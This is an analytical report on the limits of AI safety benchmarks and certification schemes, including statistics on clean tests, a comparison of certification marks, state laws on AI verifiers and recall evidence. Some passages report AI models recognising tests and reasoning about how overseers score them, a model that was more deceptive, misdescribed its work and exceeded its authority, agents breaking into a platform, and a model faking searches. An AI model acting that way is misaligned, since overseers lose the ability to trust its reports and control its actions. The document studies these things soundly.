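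Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out what eight test suites could establish. (A red team attacks a system on purpose to find its faults.) One of the suites, AdvBench, is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that does harm on 1 request in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 59%. The largest suite has 2,100 prompts, and a model with that lower rate would still pass it 12% of the time.

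Kaur seems right to conclude that safety benchmarks are good evidence against common failures but very poor evidence against rare ones, and to object to critics who call them worthless. A hospital might accept one muddled arrival time in a hundred calls, and a test of ordinary size can check for that. It would want a far lower rate of dangerous instructions about blood thinners, and the same test cannot confirm a rate that low.

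These figures assume that the prompts are independent, which is rarely true. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n, the number of prompts, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, which are among Kaur's illustrative values, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones (520/3.4). The upper limit then rises to roughly 2%.

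### When one failure outweighs a clean test

How far should a test result change someone's mind? Take two hypotheses about a model: that it does harm on 1 request in 1,000, or on half as many. A clean run of 520 prompts is slightly less likely under the riskier hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

((1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005))^520 = 0.77.

Multiplying the odds of the riskier hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who gave that hypothesis a 50% chance should lower it to 44% after a clean result. For exactly one failure in 520 prompts, the ratio is 1.54, which would raise the same person's estimate from 50% to 61%. The single failure is stronger evidence than the clean result, though neither is strong.

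The table repeats the calculation for other rates. In each row the alternative is a model with half the harm rate, and the starting probability is 50%.

| Harm rate under the riskier hypothesis | Probability of that hypothesis after a clean test | Probability after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |

In the top row, even a single failure favours the safer hypothesis, because a model with the higher rate should have failed about five times. Kaur correctly reports that a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure at this rate, but the comparison is a little misleading because both results are evidence of safety. When one rate is half the other, a single failure outweighs a clean test once the higher rate falls below about 0.69/n, which is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts.

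When testers reproduce a failure and rule out a grading mistake, they also establish that the model can produce the harmful output. No number of passes can rule out that possibility.

How much evidence a decision needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts out thinking two possible failure rates are equally likely. To accept the lower rate, the regulator would need 915 clean trials when the higher rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

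Skilled attackers may reach that standard with less testing. Suppose an expert campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, the same reduction as from about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 example. But if the expert would also break safe models 90% of the time, a failed campaign is no evidence either way. Kaur invented these percentages. To replace them with real ones, a developer would have to try the same attack on a model known to be unsafe and report how often it worked, and Kaur writes that almost no developers do this.

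### Test questions and real use

The upper limit on the failure rate applies to questions like those in the test. It applies to real use only if the testers drew their prompts at random from users' requests. Most benchmark authors instead write prompts that are difficult or plainly harmful. Such requests are rare in ordinary use, and users also ask things that no author thought of.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

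OpenAI can compare its models' test results with their behaviour in use because it has the usage logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the models' failure rates both on a standard safety test and in ChatGPT. The test, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the relevant test prompts and in 0.039% of responses to ChatGPT users. The test rate was nearly 150 times the rate in use, as one would expect from prompts selected for difficulty.

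The test erred the other way on extremism. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test results gave no basis for preferring one to another. In use, extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Even the higher rate is about 1 in 22,000, which a test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss.

The way an organisation sets up a model can matter more than which model it chose. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 34 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology under six conditions. In some conditions the models had only their own knowledge, while in others they were given sound evidence or could search for documents. The condition explained more of the variation in every safety measure than the model family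 did. The hospital would therefore need test results for its own set-up, with the same instructions and documents that the agent uses on calls.

### Whether scores predict behaviour after release

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later outcomes, in this case harm in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, concludes that benchmark performance alone "does not reliably predict real-world behaviour". The conclusion may well be true, but the two studies the review describes in support of it are less direct evidence than they sound.

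Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. This is good evidence that a benchmark can miss a serious fault, but an experiment on altered models cannot show how scores relate to harm among products that people use.

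The other study concerns a product much like the hospital's telephone agent. According to the review, models with strong benchmark performance gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Hippocratic AI ran the study on its own agent, which educates patients, makes follow-up calls and handles administrative tasks. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, writes that 6,234 US clinicians evaluated 307,038 calls. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* reports that nurses reviewed any errors the evaluators flagged, and physicians decided the harder cases.

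The clinicians were testing the agent, so these calls are weak evidence of how a test score carries over to ordinary use. The study's abstract also gives no benchmark scores to compare with the errors. It does report that the share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the fourth, and that reviewers' concerns about severe harm fell to 0.00%. About 1 call in 160 still lacked correct advice. Even if all 307,000 calls had tested the final version and none had raised a severe concern, the upper limit on the rate of severe failures would be about 1 in 100,000. Because the company sells the agent, a hospital should want someone else to repeat the tests.

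In an experiment reported by Harvard Medical School, four AI models that are now old did well on questions in the style of medical exams but worse in simulated conversations with patients. The simulated conversations were also tests, though they were closer to real use than the exam questions.

The most direct evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, because they checked forecasts against what models did after release. They followed nine kinds of prohibited content through three successive model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which gave 27 comparisons. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted whether the rate in use would rise or fall in 16 of the 27, and in 7 of the 13 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

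The test was right in 7 of 13 comparisons, which is close to guessing, but the scoring is harsh. Williams and colleagues counted the test as wrong in the three extremism comparisons, where it showed no change. Without those three, it was right in 7 of 10, so its results probably give some information about behaviour in use.

Williams and colleagues then tried a method they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and let the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts the bad replies, and their rate is the forecast. Because the conversations are a random sample of past use, the method avoids the worst mismatch between test and use. It predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of the 27 comparisons, including 12 of the 13 with larger changes.

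The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. But even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2 did about as well overall. The worst forecast underestimated by a factor of 21 how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched.

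Rates also changed during a model's deployment, and for the typical category they varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during that time, which may explain part of the variation. A forecast from the week of release can therefore go out of date even if the underlying model stays the same.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that no benchmark can predict how a deep learning system will behave. Crash tests work because the same physics governs every crash, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Nothing comparable connects a chatbot's answer to one question with its answer to the next. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a toy that refuses every dangerous request in a benchmark only because each contains the word "help". The toy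 would pass the benchmark but would still explain bomb-making to a child who left out that word.

The argument is right about handwritten benchmarks but not about all tests. A random sample can estimate how often something happens without a theory of its cause, which is why deployment simulation works. A theory becomes necessary when conditions change. Engineers can reason about car crashes at speeds they never tested, but last month's conversations are a poor guide to how a model will behave after it gains new tools. Williams and colleagues concede this, and add that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million.

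Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can run a less accurate version of the method on public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. An independent assessor could do this today for any chatbot, though nobody has shown that it works for other companies' models.

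No published study seems to link safety scores to incident rates across models from different developers. Williams and colleagues come closest, but they studied only OpenAI models and counted bad replies rather than injuries, losses or complaints. This difference matters because, as Yu and colleagues point out, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

Such a study would need many models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two safety benchmarks for AI agents appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The study would also need to measure what people do with a model's answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments that compare how well people perform a task with and without AI help, using safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks. It suggests using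 the results to identify which benchmark scores predict an increase in people's ability to do harm. That would test predictive validity directly, but so far it is only a proposal.

### Models that recognise a test

Even perfectly representative questions would mislead if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2, now several releases old, could recognise tests. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of its sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The copy correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the sessions from each kind of conventional test. It also mistook 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests, often because users were checking the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

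A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore used an AI monitor to read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. One group of tests looked for the model secretly pursuing its own aims, and the other for cheating on tasks.

| What the monitor found in GPT-5.2's reasoning | Share in the two groups of tests | Share in real conversations |
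|---|---|---|
| An explicit statement that this was an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about how overseers would check or score it | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

A model that recognises a test does not always change its answer, and these figures don't show how often this model did. But the monitors judged that reasoning about being tested influenced its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployments. That is a reason to discount a clean result on this kind of test, though the evidence does not show by how much. The measurement also relies on the model writing down its reasoning, which later models may do less openly.

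Testing with real conversations reduces the problem. In simulated deployments, all three measures of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

### Tests that change decisions

Tests are more useful when they find something wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of its results in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

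According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with restraint. The model's capability thus improved while its conduct got worse, and OpenAI could distinguish the two changes with its tests. This would have been hard to do with many of the public safety benchmarks in the previous section, since their scores tend to rise with capability.

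Giving up a launch is expensive, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously than any policy statement. It is harder to say how much the tests alone contributed, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not say which. Without the names and scores, outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was.

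OpenAI could make this decision without an accurate forecast of harm because it had seen the model overstep its authority and could compare the results with those of a model already in service. A buyer who sees a clean score has a harder task, because they have to infer from a few hundred good answers whether millions of future ones will also be good.

Withholding models that test badly makes it harder to find out how well tests predict harm. Withheld models cause no incidents among the public, so any later comparison of scores with incidents will leave out some of the worst performers. A weak correlation among released models could then mean that the tests did not predict harm, or that developers had acted on the results.

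## What a certification mark certifies

A hospital that cannot interpret a few hundred good test answers may look for a certification mark instead, because someone else has done the interpreting. Marks can certify very different things, such as a company's procedures or a single version of one product.

### The steps behind a mark

In a conformity assessment, an assessor checks a product or organisation against a standard or legal requirement. Most schemes follow the same steps.

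1. Somebody writes a standard. It can demand a result, such as no more than one wrong instruction in 10,000 calls, or a procedure, such as testing for wrong instructions before every release.
2. The applicant proposes a scope: the products, versions, sites or activities that the mark will cover.
3. The assessor collects evidence from documents, interviews, logs and tests, usually by sampling.
4. Someone decides whether the evidence meets the standard. Many schemes give this decision to a person who did not collect the evidence.
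5. The assessor checks again while the mark is valid, at fixed intervals or after a major change. Certifiers call this surveillance.
6. The issuer suspends or withdraws the mark if the holder no longer conforms.

Whether a standard requires a result or a procedure matters a great deal for safety. If it only requires the maker of a telephone agent to test for wrong instructions and record what it did about them, a vendor whose agent errs in 1 call in 50 can conform as fully as one whose agent errs in 1 call in 50,000.

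Buyers can overlook a certificate's scope. Suppose an assessor certifies a vendor's English-language scheduling agent, and a hospital buys the Spanish version, which also answers questions about blood thinners. The certificate may be accurate, but it does not cover the product the hospital bought.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. It must also write a "statement of applicability" listing the controls it has adopted and explaining why it left out others.

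A certifier checks that a developer has a process for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, and that staff follow it. The standard sets no maximum error rate or required benchmark score, so the developer decides what "safe enough" means.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it held an accredited certificate for its AI management system. Amazon Web Services had announced a similar certificate two months earlier, covering four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Customers of Amazon's other AI services could not rely on that certificate. Amazon sells access to several developers' models through Bedrock, and Bedrock customers could not treat the certificate as an assessment of those models.

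Accreditation bodies check that certifiers are themselves competent and impartial. Schellman, an American audit firm, describes itself as the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, a companion standard released in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (iTeh Standards, 2025).

Good management can still make a product safer. A vendor that records complaints and assigns someone to act on them is more likely to find out that its agent gives bad advice about fasting. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten instruments of AI governance and rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for assurance and for coverage of a system's lifecycle. It rated the standard "none" for evidence of real-world impact, which is fair. It also rated it "none" as a signal to the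 market, which seems harsh, because vendors advertise the certificate and the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers of AI agents to check for it.

### CE marking under the EU AI Act

The CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the EU laws that apply to it. It already appears on toys, machines and medical devices, and many manufacturers make the declaration without an outside assessor. The EU AI Act extends CE marking to high-risk AI systems. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documents, and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for this.

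Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. Some systems need a notified body, an assessor that a national government has approved. The first of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date depends on the kind of system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
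|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

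A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can assess its own product, sign the declaration and apply the mark. This self-assessment carries more weight than a claim in a brochure, because the authorities can demand the technical documents and fine a provider whose system does not comply. But the product can go on sale without anyone outside the company having examined it.

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into requirements an assessor can check. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, fell behind schedule, and the European Commission cited the delay as a reason for postponing the duties. Late standards matter most for biometrics, where a provider must go to a notified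 body if there is no harmonised standard to apply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the same presumption.

After a sale, the provider must monitor its system and report serious incidents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider this a strength of the Act, though they judge that its enforcement and coverage are still weaker than those of the equivalent rules for aircraft and medicines.

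Until the new dates, a CE mark on an AI product will normally refer to an EU law other than the AI Act. Software that reads X-rays, for example, may carry one as a medical device. A telephone agent that only rescheduled appointments would probably never need a mark, but one that its vendor intended to give medical advice could fall under the medical-device rules. The language model inside the agent would have no CE mark of its own, because the AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately.

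### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 comes closest of the three marks to what the hospital wants, because it covers AI agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's product listing, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

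Some of the requirements would suit a hospital well. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, an applicant must have a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. It must also have third parties test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice, and for answers outside the agent's scope. An appointments agent could fail in either way if a patient asked it about blood thinners.

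The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, describes three steps to certification. AIUC first helps the applicant close gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. AIUC then attacks the agent in tests for faults such as hallucinations (false statements that sound confident), vulnerability to prompt injection (text that tricks an agent into following an outsider's instructions), data leaks and unsafe tool use. Finally, an independent auditor reviews the other evidence.

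AIUC decides who may do that audit, and Schellman was the first firm it authorised. The British standards company BSI also takes part, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. All three firms sell these audits. Zeltser points out that certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 need accreditation from an outside body, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard.

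The best-known certificate belongs to ElevenLabs, whose platform runs more than three million voice agents for other businesses. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) states that certification involves more than 5,000 adversarial simulations modelled on documented AI failures, and that the results "proved the robustness" of the product. The same results qualified ElevenLabs for an insurance policy.

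The announcement gives no failure count, but the formula for a clean test shows what the best possible result would establish. If the product passed 5,000 independent trials of one kind of failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be

3 / 5,000 = 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700.

The simulations cover six areas, however. If AIUC divided them equally, each area would have about 833 trials and an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.36%, or 1 in 280. That is useful evidence that failures under attack are uncommon, but far too little to prove robustness. These limits also apply only to attacks like AIUC's, not to ordinary calls.

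Fixing faults before the test helps customers but makes the result harder to interpret, because AIUC tests safeguards that it helped the applicant build, and a fix that works on familiar attacks may fail on new ones. AIUC repeats the tests and updates its standard every quarter, which should reduce this problem.

Zeltser's main warning about scope is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent to submit, with which tools and data. He also notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results. He adds that a vendor can meet some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone. A hospital that built an agent on a certified platform, with its own instructions and patient leaflets, would have to find out how closely the tested agent resembled its own.

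### State laws on private verifiers

Several US states have laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the usual term for private bodies that a government has approved to assess AI systems or developers. These laws share much of their vocabulary but have quite different effects.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot that runs from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI models. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, how much risk is acceptable and how it will measure the results. The department then settles the scope and minimum standards in a separate agreement with each IVO, so models verified by different IVOs may have met different standards.

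The act requires an IVO to have procedures for reassessing a model, and suspending its verification if necessary, when the developer materially changes the training data, intended use or setting. The department may also revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the IVO's programme was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the programme.

Judges may admit verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for a harm within the approved scope. In enforcement actions by the Attorney General or a state agency, it is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defence. These provisions do not apply to a developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction, presumably so that such a developer cannot use the verification in its own defence. An analysis of the bill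 from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the pilot as a way to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, but the act itself refers to best practices for preventing harm.

California enacted two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the law disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

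Earlier versions of SB 813 went further than the law the governor signed. One version, analysed in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, included a new state commission and "advanced safety standards". Another, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. LawAI reported that the bill had failed, but the governor signed a version without the shield. People who know the law only from its sponsor's press release might overestimate it. The release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary but also presents the law as helping to ensure that AI "remains safe and beneficial".

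The second Californian law regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors register by supplying information about their services, standards and methods, and the law requires no examination.

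AB 1405 also requires every audit report to list its limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any gaps in access. A buyer could learn more from that list than from the conclusion. AB 1405 also forbids auditors to evaluate their own work. This rule would not normally apply to AIUC-1, which is a private scheme. If it did, AIUC might have to choose between helping applicants build safeguards and testing those safeguards.

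In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train.

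The developer must give the auditor access to all materials the auditor reasonably needs, but may require that they be read on the premises and not copied. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

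An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and complied with it. The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of catastrophe, so an auditor could find full compliance with lax thresholds. The law does not require the auditor to test any model, and it covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The hospital's patients are more likely to suffer harm one at a time.

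A vendor can describe its mark accurately and still leave customers with the wrong idea.

| Scheme | What the holder may truthfully claim | What a reader is likely to infer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier found that our management of AI, within the stated scope, meets the standard | The company's models are safe |
| CE mark, self-assessed | We declare that this system meets EU requirements | The EU or an outside laboratory tested it |
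| CE mark, notified body | An approved assessor found that this system conforms | It will work equally well in any hospital |
| AIUC-1 | The agent we submitted met AIUC's requirements, including adversarial tests | Every agent on the platform resists attack |
| Connecticut verification | An approved IVO found that this model met its standards for certain risks | The state found the model safe |
| California IVO designation | The state recognised our expertise in assessing AI | The state endorses the systems we assess |
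| California registration | We may conduct covered audits | The state tested our competence |
| Illinois audit | An independent auditor found that we substantially complied with the law | The auditor tested our models |

Illinois forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban may deter false claims, but a customer can draw most of the conclusions in the last column from true statements.

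### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that existing schemes leave large gaps and conclude that AI needs a better kind of certificate. Their argument starts from what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims. A vendor that pays for a safety team can't charge more than a rival that merely advertises one, so it has little commercial reason to keep the team.

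Disclosure alone does not solve this problem. Vendors withhold information to avoid legal and competitive risks, which fall mainly on those that disclose most. A certificate could let a careful vendor prove its quality to an assessor without publishing every weakness.

Investors appear to have the same difficulty as buyers. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The sample is small, and the first figure measures only what investors believe about profits. Still, the survey supports the narrower point that people who want to reward careful companies have trouble identifying them.

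The proposed certificate would cover a system in use. An independent body with no conflict of interest would award it in tiers. The basic tier would rely on records that many responsible companies already keep. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence that the system benefits people, and none of the ten instruments in the comparison requires this. The hospital's vendor might have to show that more patients completed their colonoscopies safely, rather than that fewer missed appointments.

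Evidence of benefit would help buyers, but it could also hide harm. Papakonstantinou and colleagues model their proposal on LEED, the rating system for green buildings, because it gives partial credit, so a building can be certified without a perfect score on any one criterion. Partial credit is riskier for medical advice, because an agent could offset a poor record on blood thinners by greatly improving access to care, much as a model can offset a bad HarmBench score in HELM Safety's average. The proposal includes a minimum standard for risk beneath the tiers, but this would prevent such offsetting only if it set a separate limit for each serious kind of failure.

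Companies may lack the measurements that such a scheme needs. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that the task is to standardise and verify them. This is a good answer for those developers, but a weaker one for vendors like those that left performance results off the AI FactSheet, because they may first have to start measuring.

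The other objection is that legislatures, not private certifiers, should decide what AI companies must do. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law has more authority and enforcement power, but argue that it moves too slowly. They think law should set the minimum, while certificates reward companies that exceed it and guide buyers until legislation is in place.

Their own example, SOC 2, complicates this division of labour. This auditing standard for the security of customer data began as a voluntary scheme and became practically compulsory because large companies refused to buy from suppliers without it. A mark can therefore spread without legislation, but private bodies can also end up setting rules that companies cannot avoid, without the democratic authority that Papakonstantinou and colleagues attribute to law. They want public-interest governance and independent oversight of certifiers,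 which would help. Adoption also doesn't prove quality. Zeltser writes that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of SOC 2.

The case for certification depends on whether certified systems cause less harm, and Connecticut plans to try to find out. Its Department of Consumer Protection must evaluate the state's pilot programme by 31 December 2028, and the criteria may include whether the programme met its targets for preventing harm. The pilot starts in July 2027, so the evaluators will have at most 18 months of evidence.

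## Whether certified systems are safer

No published study appears to compare the incident rates of certified and uncertified AI systems. The marks are new, and nobody keeps an incident record that covers both certified and uncertified products. Connecticut's evaluation of its pilot may be the first attempt at such a comparison.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 6% of uncertified telephone agents cause a serious recorded incident in a year, and that the figure for certified agents is 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

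(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.06 − 0.03)² = 745

agents in each group.

If careful vendors are more willing to apply for certification, certified agents could cause fewer incidents even if certification did nothing to make them safer. A buyer such as a hospital could still use the mark to pick a safer agent, but a regulator trying to prevent harm would need to know whether the scheme caused vendors to improve.

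Researchers have studied one or other of these questions for medical devices, websites, factories and cars.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The closest thing to a compulsory safety mark for AI is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 against the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

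Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. Makers often support the claim with laboratory tests and results on stored data, such as old scans, and seldom have to run a trial with patients. The FDA can therefore clear an AI tool without evidence of how doctors perform when they use it.

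Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. This suggests that the content of an assessment matters, but it is only a correlation. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may have pushed these companies to launch early. The companies may also have had more customers to notice faults.

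The study cannot show whether clearance reduces harm. Selling an uncleared device is generally illegal, so there was no uncleared group for comparison. It does show that a buyer should not treat clearance as the end of testing, particularly in the first year.

### Websites that bought a seal

Voluntary marks carry a risk of adverse selection that compulsory marks avoid. The least trustworthy sellers may have the most to gain from a mark, and if the assessor is lenient, they can end up over-represented among its holders.

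Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that 5.4% of websites that paid for a privacy seal from TRUSTe were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other popular sites. He judged trustworthiness using independent data from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked programs downloaded from websites for spyware and signed up with new email addresses to measure how much junk mail arrived. The difference persisted among complex commercial sites, whose operators have more opportunities to misbehave.

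Sites with the seal had odds of 94.6 to 5.4, or about 17.5, of being trustworthy, and sites without it had odds of 97.5 to 2.5, or 39, so the seal multiplied the odds by about 0.45. The equivalent figure for the invented lenient assessor in the first section was 1.6, so even that assessor's mark would have been a better sign of trustworthiness than TRUSTe's.

In TRUSTe's defense, its seal concerned privacy policies and did not certify that a site was free of spyware or junk mail. A site could disclose an unpleasant practice, follow its own policy and still deserve the seal. But most visitors would have understood it more broadly, and they would have been wrong to feel safer on the sites that displayed it.

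Adverse selection is not inevitable. Sites also paid for a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, a US business association, but those that had it were slightly more trustworthy than average. Edelman attributes this to more careful screening.

Screening can also lapse after the first certificate. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped its promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013.

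### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

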